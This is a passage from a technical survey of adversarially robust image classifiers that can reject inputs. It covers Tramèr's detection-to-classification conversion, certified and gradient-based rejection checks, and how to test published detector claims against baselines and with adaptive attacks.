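A certificate shows only that the label is stable. If f is wrong everywhere around z, g accepts z with the wrong label. The certifying program may also contain mistakes that make g accept inputs it should reject. A common way to calculate L approaches the true value from below, so stopping early underestimates L and overstates the certified radius. *Lipschitz Thinking* reports that researchers found exploitable flaws in GloRo's reference code. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits at a Euclidean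 radius of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that radius.

### How certified results compare with the theory

Certified results are a fairly clean test of the theorem, because no stronger attack can lower them later. Tramèr compared an ordinary classifier from Zhang et al. (2020) with a rejecting one from Sheikholeslami et al. (2021). On CIFAR-10, the ordinary classifier has a certified accuracy of 39% at radius 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. The rejecting one has 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255.

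Newer ordinary classifiers do better. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* introduced AD-CERT, a training method that reaches 65.08% at 2/255 and 35.84% at 8/255. It also lists SortNet, a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, at 40.39% for 8/255. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes Lipschitz-based methods as the clear leaders at that radius. The table shows what the theorem gives for each.

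| Ordinary classifier | Radius without rejection | Certified accuracy | Radius with rejection after conversion | Sheikholeslami and colleagues at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 4/255 | 39% | 8/255 | 37% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 8/255 | 33% | 16/255 | 32% |
| AD-CERT | 2/255 | 65.08% | 4/255 | not listed |
| AD-CERT | 8/255 | 35.84% | 16/255 | 32% |
| SortNet | 8/255 | 40.39% | 16/255 | 32% |

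The close match in the first two rows suggests that, with the methods of that time, the option to reject doubled the radius and gave no other benefit, though these are only two comparisons on one dataset. Tramèr also cautions that the theorem is less informative for certified classifiers, since anyone with unlimited computing time could certify more images.

The converted classifier does not have to be slow, however, because the certifier that proved the 39% can also run on each new input. Training a classifier to reject then helps mainly by letting it answer more of the clean images, since the converted one answers only 39% of them correctly.

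In the last row, conversion alone would beat the trained rejecting classifier from 2021 by about eight points. In a later paper, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (2022), Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues gave the network several "reject" labels instead of one and reported better trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. Adding labels was not enough, so they also had to train the network to use all of them.

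AD-CERT's results come from a verifier that takes much longer than a single run of the network, but it causes few unnecessary rejections. At 2/255, the network withstands attacks on 68.39% of images and the verifier proves robustness on 65.08%, so an exact check would accept at most another 3.31% of clean images.

That holds only for networks trained to be verifiable. AD-CERT learns from a "teacher" network trained on attacked images. The teacher withstands attacks on 72.41% of images at the same radius, but the verifier did not prove it robust on any of the first ten images within its limit of 1,000 seconds. A classifier that used this verifier to check the teacher's answers would reject nearly everything.

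### Using a gradient search for the check

For networks that are robust under attack but hard to certify, g can search for label changes as an attacker would. Chen and colleagues built such a defence, called consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR). Laidlaw and Feizi, and also Tramèr, had described the same check before, but Chen and colleagues were the first to implement and test it systematically.

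CPR first records the label the network gives the input. It then changes the input in small steps, each in the direction that most raises the loss for that label, while staying within a fixed distance of the original. If the network gives the end point a different label, CPR rejects the input. On CIFAR-10 it takes ten steps of 0.001 per colour value, up to a distance of 0.0055, or about 1.4/255. Each step requires one forward and one backward pass through the network, and reading the two labels takes two more forward passes.

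This search can miss a label change, and the consequences are worse than in the first conversion. There, a failed search only led to a guess. Here, a failed search makes g accept an input that may have the wrong label, and nothing warns it that the search has failed. The bound becomes

R_ε^rej(g) ≤ β + m

where m is the share of clean inputs on which f is robust at ε/2, but for which an attacker can find a point within ε that f mislabels and where the search misses every label change.

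The same failures look like an improvement on clean inputs. When the search misses label changes, g rejects fewer clean images, and if the search never finds any, g never rejects and has the same clean accuracy as f. High clean accuracy is therefore no evidence that the check works. Measuring m requires an adaptive attack that looks for inputs that f mislabels and for which the search finds no label change.

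### Choosing the rejection radius

The distance that g searches is its rejection radius, s. So far s has been ε/2, which is the best choice if there is no penalty for rejecting an altered input. But g can then reject inputs that are almost identical to a clean image. If f is robust on x only just up to ε/2, g accepts x but rejects an input a tiny step closer to the boundary.

Suppose instead that g must correctly answer every input within a smaller distance r of a clean input, and may reject only inputs at distances between r and ε. Let a be the radius at which f is robust. Two conditions then apply.

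- From a point at distance r, the search reaches points up to r + s from the clean input. It must find no label change there, so r + s ≤ a.
- From a point at distance ε, the search must get back to where f is certain to be right. So ε − s ≤ a.

Adding the two gives ε + r ≤ 2a. The smallest radius that works is therefore

a = (ε + r)/2, with s = (ε − r)/2.

For ε = 8/255 and r = 2/255, f has to be robust at 5/255 and g has to search up to 3/255. Then g does not reject an input at distance 2/255, because its search extends only to 5/255, where f is still robust. Nor does g accept an input at distance 8/255 with a wrong label, because its search reaches back to 5/255. The table shows other choices for the same ε, in units of 1/255.

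| Must answer within r | f must be robust at a | Rejection radius s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 6 | 7 | 1 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 |

The first row is Tramèr's theorem and the last is ordinary classification. Each extra unit of r costs half a unit of robustness.

Chen and colleagues proved the same relation in a different form. They write r as αε and s as δε, and show that the error of g is at most the robust error of f at radius (α + δ)ε or (1 − δ)ε, whichever is larger. In the example, α is ¼, so the two radii are equal when δ is ⅜, which gives s = 3/255 and a radius of 5/255, as above. Any other δ makes the larger radius grow. For a search of 1/255, f would have to be robust at 7/255, and for a search of 4/255, at 6/255. They state the theorem for two classes, but the two conditions above do not depend on the number of classes.

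They also show that the bound cannot be improved in general. The line illustrates why. With the boundary at 5, an attacker who starts from 0 can force a rejection at 5 − s and a wrong answer at 5 + s, so increasing the search distance s by one unit moves the first wrong answer one unit further away and the first rejection one unit closer.

The rule also works in the other direction for distances such as L∞ and L2, where there is a point at every fraction of the way between two inputs. Suppose a rejecting classifier is correct everywhere within r of x, and either correct or rejects everywhere within ε. If an attacker moves x by at most (ε + r)/2, a search within (ε − r)/2 of the moved input can reach a point within r of x, which the classifier accepts. The search also stays within ε of x, so any accepted point it finds has the correct label. A rejecting classifier that meets the example's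 requirements could therefore be turned into an ordinary one that is robust at 5/255, whereas plain robustness with rejection at 8/255 would give only 4/255.

A smaller rejection radius also makes g more accurate on clean inputs. g answers a clean input correctly exactly when f is robust on it at radius s, so the clean accuracy of g is the robust accuracy of f at s. Chen and colleagues chose the largest s that rejected only about 5% of the clean CIFAR-10 images that the network labels correctly. On handwritten digits, where they allowed 1%, this gave a radius of 0.1.

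### Putting a price on rejection

A fixed inner radius treats a rejection just inside it as a complete failure and one just outside it as free. Chen and colleagues allow for anything in between with a rejection loss, ℓ(d), which is the cost of rejecting an input at distance d from the clean one. It lies between 0 and 1 and never rises with distance. They call this stratified rejection, and use two kinds of loss:

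Step: ℓ(d) = 1 if d ≤ α₀ε, and 0 otherwise

Ramp: ℓ(d) = (1 − d/ε)^t

For each clean input, the attacker picks the outcome with the higher loss, either a wrong answer (loss 1) or a rejection (loss ℓ(d)). The total robust loss is the average of these losses over all clean inputs. Suppose an attacker can never get a wrong answer for some image but can force a rejection with a perturbation as small as ε/4. The ramp loss for that image is 0.75 for t = 1 and about 0.32 for t = 4. With a step at α₀ = 0.1, the loss is 0.

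A designer may not know in advance which loss suits the application. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend publishing a curve, s(α), which gives the error for every inner radius αε from zero to ε. The total loss for any ℓ can be computed from this curve. For a step loss, it is the curve's value at α₀, and for a ramp loss with t = 1, it is the area under the curve.

They tested CPR on networks trained on attacked images, using several attacks designed for each defence. The table shows their results for CIFAR-10. The "confidence threshold" rejects an input when the probability of the top label is too low. The column for clean images gives the share of images accepted multiplied by the accuracy on the accepted images.

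| Classifier | Clean images answered correctly | Robust accuracy with rejection at 8/255 | At 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network without rejection | 84.8% | 47.6% | 10.8% |
| Same network, confidence threshold | 78.8% | 50.0% | 10.5% |
| Same network, CPR | 80.5% | 56.7% | 17.1% |
| RCD | 86.3% | 46.7% | 9.5% |
| CCAT | 84.7% | 27.7% | 8.8% |

CPR gains nine points at 8/255 and loses about four on clean images. The confidence threshold loses more on clean images, and it gains much less because an attacker can look for wrong answers with high confidence. The gain from CPR is smaller than a full doubling of the radius would suggest. With a search radius of 1.4/255, the network must be robust at 6.6/255 for the theory to protect inputs perturbed by up to 8/255.

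The results on handwritten digits allow a closer check of the theory. Chen and colleagues trained the networks for a radius of 0.3 and attacked them at 0.4, where robust accuracy without rejection was zero. Since CPR searches up to 0.1, its robust accuracy with rejection at 0.4 should be at least the network's robust accuracy at 0.3. One network's measured robust accuracy was 84.7% at 0.3 and 90.4% with CPR at 0.4, in line with the theorem. Another's was 89.3% at 0.3 but only 86.7% with CPR at 0.4, which would be impossible if the measurements and the search were exact. Either that network's true robust accuracy at 0.3 is below 89.3%, or the gradient search missed some label changes.

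The choice of loss can change the ranking. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CCAT has a total loss of 0.723 when rejections of altered images carry no penalty. If rejecting images altered within a twentieth of the radius counts as an error, its loss rises to 1.000, the worst possible value. CPR's loss is 0.433 in both cases. On handwritten digits at 0.3, CPR has the lowest loss under each of the step functions tested, but under the ramp with t = 2 its loss is 0.133, compared with 0.075 for a confidence threshold on one of the same networks. CPR often rejects images with larger alterations that the network would have labelled correctly, and this ramp still penalizes those rejections.

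If every rejection within the radius counts as an error, CPR is worse than having no rejection. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy at 8/255 is at most 44.4%, compared with 47.6% for the network without it.

### Scoring by coverage

Other researchers measure the trade-off between a classifier's coverage, the share of inputs it accepts, and its risk, the share of accepted inputs it gets wrong. Raising the threshold for acceptance usually lowers both, so the result is a curve of risk against coverage.

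In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) applied these measures to networks trained on attacked images. They attacked CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 with AutoAttack and measured the share a network could answer with at most 5% of its answers wrong. This coverage was 26%, 23% and 18% for three strong training methods. The method with 23% coverage, IKL-AT, correctly labels about 55 of every 100 attacked images when it has to answer all of them. To keep the risk at 5%, it must refuse about 33 of those 55, because it cannot distinguish them from the images it mislabels.

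Higher robust accuracy does not reliably improve the refusals. Sournac and colleagues summarize each curve by the share of all inputs that the network accepts and gets wrong, averaged over all thresholds. Compared with standard training on attacked images, IKL-AT raises the average of clean and attacked accuracy from 68.05% to 69.90% but slightly worsens this error score, from 7.85 to 8.00. Their own method, which also trains the network to keep its uncertainty stable under attack, improves both, to 71.84% and 6.52.

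Rejecting an image lowers coverage by the same amount whether the image was altered slightly or heavily. Coverage also depends on which altered version of each image the attack happens to produce. AutoAttack does not try to evade rejection, so an adaptive attack could reduce the coverage at 5% risk further. The conversions apply only to errors defined over every point within the radius, so they cannot turn a coverage figure into a claim about an ordinary classifier at half the radius.

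## Checking a published claim against the conversion

Tramèr asks readers to imagine two papers about CIFAR-10. One reports an ordinary classifier with 90% robust accuracy at an L∞ radius of 4/255. The other reports a detector with 90% robust accuracy with rejection at 8/255. Specialists would doubt the first claim, because in 2022 the best ordinary classifier trained without outside data reached about 79% at 4/255. The second claim is harder to judge, because detection has no comparable record of results. But by the first conversion, it implies an ordinary classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. Readers should therefore find the two claims about equally surprising, unless they think that a long search can by itself make a classifier more robust.

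### The procedure

The check uses only published figures, so a reader can do it without access to the detector.

1. Find the metric and the radius, and put the radius on the scale from 0 to 1. For example, a Euclidean radius of 1,020 on the scale from 0 to 255 is a radius of 4.0.
2. Convert the reported figures into a robust accuracy with rejection.
3. Halve the radius.
4. Find the highest robust accuracy that any ordinary classifier has reached on the same dataset at the halved radius, in the same metric and with a similar amount of training data. This is the baseline.
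5. Compare the figure from step 2 with the baseline.

Step 2 needs the most care. Many papers give two error rates in place of a robust accuracy. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean inputs that the detector rejects. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of altered inputs that it fails to reject. Tramèr combines them with the clean error, which here means the share of clean inputs that the underlying classifier mislabels:

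Robust accuracy with rejection ≥ 1 − (FPR + FNR + clean error)

Each rate covers one of the three ways a detector can fail on an image, so the share of images with at least one failure is at most the sum of the three rates.

The true share is usually smaller because the sum counts some images more than once. If the classifier mislabels a clean image and the detector also rejects it, that image adds to two of the rates but is only one failure. The formula therefore tends to understate what a paper claims. This doesn't matter when a claim looks too good, because a claim that beats the baseline when understated would beat it by more with the exact figure.

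The FNR should be the rate under the best possible attack, but many papers measure it with a few fixed attacks. Tramèr treats these figures as estimates of the worst case. The formula then gives the robustness that the paper's claim implies, which may be far from the detector's actual robustness.

Some papers report only an AUC, the probability that the detector scores a random altered image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Tramèr left these papers out because an AUC alone gives no useful bound. It summarizes the detector's behaviour over all rejection thresholds, while the formula needs both error rates at a single threshold. Suppose two detectors both have an AUC of 0.95 and a clean error of 5%. One might detect 95% of attacks without rejecting any clean images, in which case the formula gives 90%. The other might have an FPR and FNR that add up to at least 32% at every threshold,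 so the formula gives no more than 63%. At a halved radius of 4/255, 90% would be a remarkable result, while 63% would be ordinary. The score that Sournac and colleagues use to summarize risk and coverage also averages over thresholds, so it cannot be used in the formula either.

The published figures used in step 4 are rarely for exactly the halved radius, but figures at other radii still bound the baseline because robust accuracy can't rise as the radius grows. A network's accuracy at a larger radius is a lower bound, and the best accuracy at a smaller radius is an upper bound.

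### Two claims worked through

Raghuram and colleagues presented a detector at ICML 2021. On CIFAR-10, its classifier mislabels 5% of clean images. Under adaptive attacks with a Euclidean radius of 4.0, the detector misses at most 19% of altered images while rejecting at most 20% of clean ones. These rates add up to at most 44%, so the robust accuracy with rejection is at least 56%. If the three kinds of failure overlapped as much as possible, this accuracy could be as high as 80%.

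Half the radius is 2.0. The best ordinary classifier Tramèr knew of at that radius was a 2021 network by Rebuffi and colleagues, which had a robust accuracy of 10%. The detector's figures therefore imply an ordinary classifier that withstands attacks on more than five times as many images. Raghuram and colleagues had followed good practice by designing attacks specifically for their detector, but Tramèr concludes that these attacks were probably far from the strongest possible, and that a better one would break the detector.

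According to its reported figures, a detector that Miller and colleagues published in 2019 has a robust accuracy with rejection of at least 75% on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean radius of 2.9. At half that radius, 1.45, the network by Rebuffi and colleagues reached a robust accuracy of 30%. If the detector's figures were right, combining the detector with a long search would give an ordinary classifier with a robust accuracy of 75% at the smaller radius, 45 points more than the best classifier of 2022.

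### Fourteen detectors against the baseline

Tramèr applied the same check to 14 published detectors, two of which had results on two datasets, making 16 comparisons. For 12 of the 14, the implied accuracy was higher than the best ordinary classifier's. Tramèr chose the detectors partly because their figures were easy to translate, so they are not a random sample of the field. The table gives most of the comparisons. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, and ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

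| Detector | Dataset | Claimed radius | Implied accuracy at half the radius (at least) | Ordinary classifier at half the radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues (2018) | MNIST | Euclidean 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Raghuram and colleagues (2021) | MNIST | Euclidean 8.9 | 74% | 0% |
| Yin and colleagues (2020) | CIFAR-10 | Euclidean 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| Feinman and colleagues (2017) | CIFAR-10 | Euclidean 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
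| Miller and colleagues (2019) | CIFAR-10 | Euclidean 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues (2021) | CIFAR-10 | Euclidean 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Ma and Liu (2019) | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| Roth and colleagues (2019) | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Lee and colleagues (2018) | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Li and colleagues (2019) | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
| Ma and Liu (2019) | ImageNet | L∞ 2/255 | 68% | 55% |
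| Jha and colleagues (2019) | ImageNet | L∞ 2/255 | 30% | 55% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017) | ImageNet | L∞ 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| Yu and colleagues (2019) | ImageNet | L∞ 26/255 | 7% | 5% |

Two of the 14 detectors, those by Roth and colleagues and by Jha and colleagues, stay below the baseline. Of the other 12, Yu and colleagues' detector exceeds it by two points, and two more exceed it by less than ten. The remaining nine exceed it by more than ten points on at least one dataset, and theirs are the results that need explaining.

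Tramèr's choice of baselines affects the margins. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr tested the ordinary network with only one of the attacks in AutoAttack. This weaker test makes the network look better, which favours the detectors. On ImageNet, however, the ordinary networks dated from 2019 and later ones may well have been better, so the smaller margins there are weak evidence.

Tramèr's main explanation for the large margins is that most of these papers tested their detectors only against fixed attacks. They showed that a detector caught several known attacks and concluded that it would catch any attack. Other papers did try adaptive attacks, but those attacks were probably too weak.

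The MNIST result of Raghuram and colleagues is wrong whatever the baseline. They report that at a Euclidean radius of 8.9, the detector misses at most 5% of attacks and rejects at most 20% of clean images. But 8.9 is much more than the average distance between an MNIST image and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker can often replace a picture of a 4, say, with a genuine picture of a 9. The detector accepts at least 80% of genuine images, so it should usually accept the replacement and label it "9", which counts as an error because the original was a 4. No detector can reject such replacements without also rejecting clean images. The score is also meaningless at such a large radius, since "9" is the correct answer for the picture the detector receives.

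### The baselines in 2025 and 2026

Ordinary classifiers have improved since Tramèr's survey, so some of the verdicts could have changed. In late 2020, according to RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, the best CIFAR-10 network trained without extra data had a robust accuracy of 57.14% at 8/255 and 74.50% at a Euclidean radius of 0.5. By April 2026, the leaderboard's best figure at 8/255 was 73.71%, from a network in Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues' *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks that network first.

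The leaderboard does not list every network. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports slightly higher figures under AutoAttack, 74.97% at 8/255 and 86.06% at a Euclidean radius of 0.5. Its networks are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. The network for 8/255 labels 95.76% of clean images correctly.

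These two radii are enough to check several of the claims. Lee and colleagues' claim implies an ordinary classifier with 81% at 10/255. Such a classifier would also have at least 81% at 8/255, because every change within 8/255 is also within 10/255. No published network achieves that, so the claim still exceeds the baseline. The same reasoning applies to Li and colleagues' 80% at 13/255. Yin and colleagues' claim implies 90% at a Euclidean radius of 0.85, and the best published figure at the smaller radius of 0.5 is only 86.06%.

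For the other claims, the table below gives the highest known figures as ranges, with Tramèr's baseline at the lower end and the figure from Wu and colleagues at the upper end. Wu and colleagues' L∞ figure also limits what is possible at a Euclidean radius of 2.0, because changing every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of only about 1.74.

| Detector | Implied accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Range for the best ordinary classifier now | Does the claim still exceed it? |
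|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 81% at L∞ 10/255 | 59% to 74.97% | yes |
| Li and colleagues | 80% at L∞ 13/255 | 44% to 74.97% | yes |
| Yin and colleagues | 90% at Euclidean 0.85 | 66% to 86.06% | yes |
| Ma and Liu | 96% at L∞ 2/255 | 85% or more | very probably |
| Miller and colleagues | 75% at Euclidean 1.45 | 30% to 86.06% | very probably |
| Raghuram and colleagues | 56% at Euclidean 2.0 | 10% to 74.97% | very probably |
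| Feinman and colleagues | 43% at Euclidean 1.35 | 36% to 86.06% | uncertain |
| Roth and colleagues | 66% at L∞ 4/255 | 79% or more | no, as in 2022 |

By Tramèr's figures, the 2021 network had a robust accuracy of 66% at a Euclidean radius of 0.85, 36% at 1.35, 30% at 1.45 and 10% at 2.0. Miller and colleagues' claim would be ordinary now only if a newer network reached 75% at 1.45, which is more than the 2021 network had even at 0.85. Raghuram and colleagues' claim would require 56% at 2.0, and the 2021 network's accuracy fell to that level somewhere between 0.85 and 1.35. Progress on that scale seems unlikely, because the best figure at 8/255 has risen by about ten points since Rebuffi and colleagues' best network without outside data, which has 64.58%.

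A ten-point gain would be enough to overturn the verdict on Feinman and colleagues' claim, which was only seven points above the baseline. By contrast, Ma and Liu's claim implies a robust accuracy of 96% at 2/255, while the best network at 8/255 correctly labels slightly less than 96% of images even without an attack. A network trained for the smaller radius would probably do better on clean images, but to reach 96% it would have to lose almost no accuracy under attack.

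The 30 defended ImageNet networks in Bunzel's survey have an average robust accuracy of 46.69% at 4/255. Hendrycks and Gimpel's claim implies 76% at 5/255. The ten most robust networks in the survey label an average of 77.94% of clean images correctly, so a network with similar clean accuracy would have to resist nearly every attack to match the claim. The verdict on their claim very probably stands. Ma and Liu's ImageNet claim implies 68% at 1/255, a quarter of the radius used for Bunzel's average. The best of the 30 networks may well reach 68% there, so Ma and Liu's claim may no longer be remarkable.

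### A detector from 2026

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) give enough detail in *Learning to Verify* to apply the full procedure. Their detector leaves an existing classifier unchanged and adds a second network, the verifier. The classifier chooses a label, and the detector rejects the input if the verifier gives that label too low a probability. They train the verifier on images altered to fool both networks, and they test the detector with attacks that take its rejection rule into account.

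On CIFAR-10, the classifier mislabels 7.02% of clean images and the detector rejects 5.55% of them. At an L∞ radius of 8/255, it fails to reject 57.50% of the successful attacks made with APGD, a strong gradient-based method. The formula gives

1 − (0.0555 + 0.5750 + 0.0702) = 0.2993

or about 30%. At half the radius, 4/255, ordinary classifiers reach at least 79%, so the claim passes easily.

The paper also reports the detection rate at two other thresholds, and a reader should use whichever threshold gives the smallest sum of the false positive and false negative rates. When the detector rejects 1% of clean images, it catches 21.53% of attacks, so the sum is 79.47%. When it rejects 5%, it catches 38.57% and the sum is 66.43%. The threshold used above gives 63.05%, the smallest of the three.

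Details of the paper's tests narrow the range. Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked only images that the classifier labels correctly, so the 57.50% applies to about 93% of the images, which raises the lower bound to about 34%. An upper bound comes from assuming that the rejected clean images add no failures of their own, because each is either mislabeled by the classifier or has an altered version that an attacker can get past the detector. At least 96.4% of attacks in their tests fooled the classifier, so the robust accuracy with rejection is at most about 41%. This bound may be too high, because each attack aimed for one chosen wrong label, whereas a real attacker could try all nine.

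The same detector does much worse against attacks within a Euclidean radius of 3.0, where it fails to reject 95.63% of successful ones. The three rates add up to 108%, and the formula's lower bound is below zero. Any detector satisfies such a bound, so it gives no information about this one. The 95.63% rate is enough to show that the detector fails, without a comparison to a baseline.

### What it means to exceed the baseline

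If a detector's claimed robustness exceeds the baseline, either the detector amounts to a breakthrough in ordinary robust classification, although a slow one to run, or the claim is wrong. The comparison alone cannot show which is true, because it does not identify any image on which the detector fails.

There are still good reasons to suspect an error. Many of the detectors in the survey apply a simple statistical test to a network's internal values. Similarly simple ideas for ordinary classifiers, such as removing noise or compressing the image, have failed, so it would be odd if a simple test could produce the most robust classifier known. Also, none of the papers mentioned that its results would imply such a classifier. Tramèr compares this to a warning sign that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested for mathematical proofs: the method would also prove something much stronger,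 and perhaps false, that the authors never discuss.

Later tests support the suspicion. According to Tramèr, stronger attacks completely broke many of the surveyed detectors. More recently, Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked a detector that uses a simplified version of Lee and colleagues' method, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those typical of its class. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, every attack that fooled the classifier also got past the detector, although Lee and colleagues' figures imply a robust accuracy with rejection of 81% at 20/255. Other work has not produced the breakthrough either. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) still describe neural networks as nowhere near as robust as human vision after more than a decade of work.

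Tramèr argues that if authors trust a result that exceeds the baseline, they should say openly that it implies a breakthrough in robust classification. He does not ask reviewers to reject every such paper, but readers should examine it as closely as any other claimed breakthrough. They can start by checking whether each attack was meant to fool the classifier and evade the detector at the same time, and whether anyone other than the detector's designers has attacked it.

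### What it means to pass

A claim that stays below the baseline may be just as wrong as one that exceeds it. Roth and colleagues' detector passed the check, with an implied accuracy of 66% at 4/255 against a baseline of 79%, but Tramèr and three colleagues had already defeated it in 2020 with an attack designed for it. The check only compares the size of a claim with the baseline. If a detector's true robust accuracy with rejection were zero, its designers could still pass by testing it with weak attacks and reporting 66%.

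Passing the check also doesn't show that the option to reject is useful. That requires comparing the claim with ordinary classifiers at the full radius. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues' network scores 74.97% without rejecting anything, so Roth and colleagues' 66% would not be an improvement today, even if it were true.

A comparison with similar networks is fairer to a new method. Vashagh and Razavi-Far used a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, and no synthetic images. An ordinary ResNet-18 on the RobustBench leaderboard, also trained without extra data, has a robust accuracy of 52.48% at 8/255, compared with 34% to 41% for their detector. The ordinary network labels 85.71% of clean images correctly, while the detector correctly answers at least 87.43%. The detector therefore offers a small gain on clean images and doesn't require retraining an existing classifier.

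The most believable claims of progress fall between the two baselines, above the best ordinary result at the full radius and below the best at half the radius. For 8/255 on CIFAR-10, this range now runs from about 75% to at least 79%, and its upper end is probably several points higher, given how much the figures at 8/255 have risen. Chen and colleagues measured a gain for CPR from 47.6% to 56.7% at 8/255, which is within the corresponding range for its network. The result is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it still comes from their attacks.

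### Objections to the comparison

The baseline keeps changing, so a claim that looks impossible one year may look ordinary a few years later. The verdict on Feinman and colleagues' claim may already have changed. Anyone who uses the check should therefore give the date and source of the baseline, and should treat a margin of a few points as inconclusive. Larger margins are more reliable. Better attacks may also lower a measured baseline, which would make a suspicious claim look even less likely.

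The baseline may also have a limit. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on datasets of different sizes and quality, and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off at a robust accuracy of about 90% at 8/255, however large the network and the dataset become. From a small human study, they estimated that people would also score about 90%, because roughly one altered image in ten no longer fits its original label. If they are right, a detector with a claimed 95% at 16/255 would imply an ordinary classifier that is more accurate than people at 8/255, and later baselines would be unlikely to reach that accuracy.

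A more basic objection is that comparing the converted classifier with the best ordinary classifiers may be unfair, because they all run quickly and its slow search could take longer than the age of the universe to label an image. If that much computing time can make a classifier far more robust, a detector's high score would be no surprise. Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to turn computing time into robustness in this way, and that the evidence points to a shortage of data instead. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for an artificial task with two bell-shaped clouds of points, a more robust classifier needs more training examples no matter how much computing power it has. On CIFAR-10, training on attacked images can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images. The errors appear on new images, where more computation does not obviously help.

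Researchers have constructed artificial tasks for which a robust classifier exists but no fast method can find one. Tramèr doubts that classifying photographs is such a task, because human vision is fast and copes with small changes to an image. Human vision shows that a fast robust classifier is possible, but a slow one might still be easier to build with current methods, and Tramèr treats the question as open.

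Results since 2022 somewhat weaken the reply. Much of the recent progress comes from synthetic images, made by generators trained on CIFAR-10's own training photographs. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million such images. In a test by Wu and colleagues, a vision transformer trained only on the original photographs had a robust accuracy of 56.85% at 8/255 under a 40-step gradient attack. When synthetic images made up 90% of the training mix, robust accuracy was 73.77%. Designers can therefore use computation to improve robustness without collecting more photographs. But they use that computation for training, while the conversion uses it to search near each input, so these results are no evidence that such a search could add 45 points.

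The last objection is that a detector may owe its score to extra training examples. In late 2020, the best network trained with additional photographs had 65.87% robust accuracy at 8/255, almost nine points more than the best one trained without them. The conversion uses no new examples, so the comparison is fair only if the detector and the baseline were trained on similar data.

Synthetic images complicate the choice, because RobustBench does not count them as extra data. In April 2026, the best network on its list that used neither additional photographs nor synthetic images had a robust accuracy of 58.09% at 8/255. Suppose a new detector, trained only on the original photographs, has a claimed robust accuracy with rejection of 65% at 16/255. The conversion implies 65% at 8/255, which is seven points above 58.09% but well below the 74.97% of Wu and colleagues. Their network ultimately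 draws on the same photographs, so 65% is possible from that data. The claim would still be notable, because the detector would have made better use of the photographs than any ordinary network trained on them directly.

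## Attacking a classifier that can reject

A comparison with ordinary classifiers can cast doubt on a robustness claim, but only an attack can produce an image on which the classifier fails. A classifier that can reject must both accept and mislabel that image, so an attack that aims for only one of these may find few such images even when many exist.

### What to count

To measure robust accuracy with rejection at radius ε, a tester does the following for each clean test image.

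1. Run the whole classifier, including its rejection rule, on the clean image. If it rejects or mislabels the image, count a failure.
2. Otherwise, run several attacks, each of which proposes altered images within ε.
3. Run the whole classifier on every proposal. If it accepts any of them with a wrong label, count a failure.

The result is the share of images without a failure. Chen and colleagues used 1,000 test images, so the sampling error is about three percentage points either way. A poor choice of attacks in step 2 can cause a much larger error.

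On the line from the earlier examples, the underlying classifier switches from A to B at 5, and the rejecting classifier refuses everything from 1 to just below 9. Suppose an attacker starts from 0, where the correct label is A, and may move the input by up to 9.5. A standard attack looks only for an input that the underlying classifier mislabels, so it can stop at 5. The rejecting classifier refuses that input, and the tester records a successful defence. But the rejecting classifier accepts every input from 9 to 9.5 and labels it B, so it is not robust at radius 9.5.

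With images too, an attack that only raises the classification loss doesn't take the detector into account, so it often produces images that the detector rejects. AutoAttack also stops working on an image as soon as one of its four attacks fools the underlying classifier. If the detector rejects that altered image, AutoAttack still doesn't try the remaining attacks, which might have found one that fools both the classifier and the detector.

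### Putting the detector into the loss

The obvious remedy is a joint loss, which adds a term for evading the detector to the term for fooling the classifier. Carlini and Wagner did this by merging the two networks into one classifier G with an extra label, "reject":

G(z)ᵢ = Zᵢ(z) for each of the N ordinary labels

G(z)_{N+1} = (D(z) + 1) · maxᵢ Zᵢ(z)

Here Zᵢ(z) is the network's score for label i, and D(z) is the detector's output, which is positive when it rejects z. If the highest ordinary score is 10 and D is 0.2, "reject" scores 12 and wins. If D is −0.2, "reject" scores 8 and the top ordinary label wins. An attacker can treat G as an ordinary classifier and aim for one chosen wrong label, because any input to which G assigns that label has both fooled the classifier and evaded the detector.

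A joint loss works only if its parts have similar scales. One of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner studied runs the network many times with random parts switched off, and rejects the input if the answers vary too much. They first attacked it using a merged classifier like the one above, and the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. The attack fell short because its loss included the variation in the network's probabilities, which can differ by several orders of magnitude, so no fixed weight could balance this term against the others. They then defeated the detector with a different objective. If they had stopped at the first attack, the detector would have seemed fairly robust to adaptive attacks.

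### When the two goals conflict

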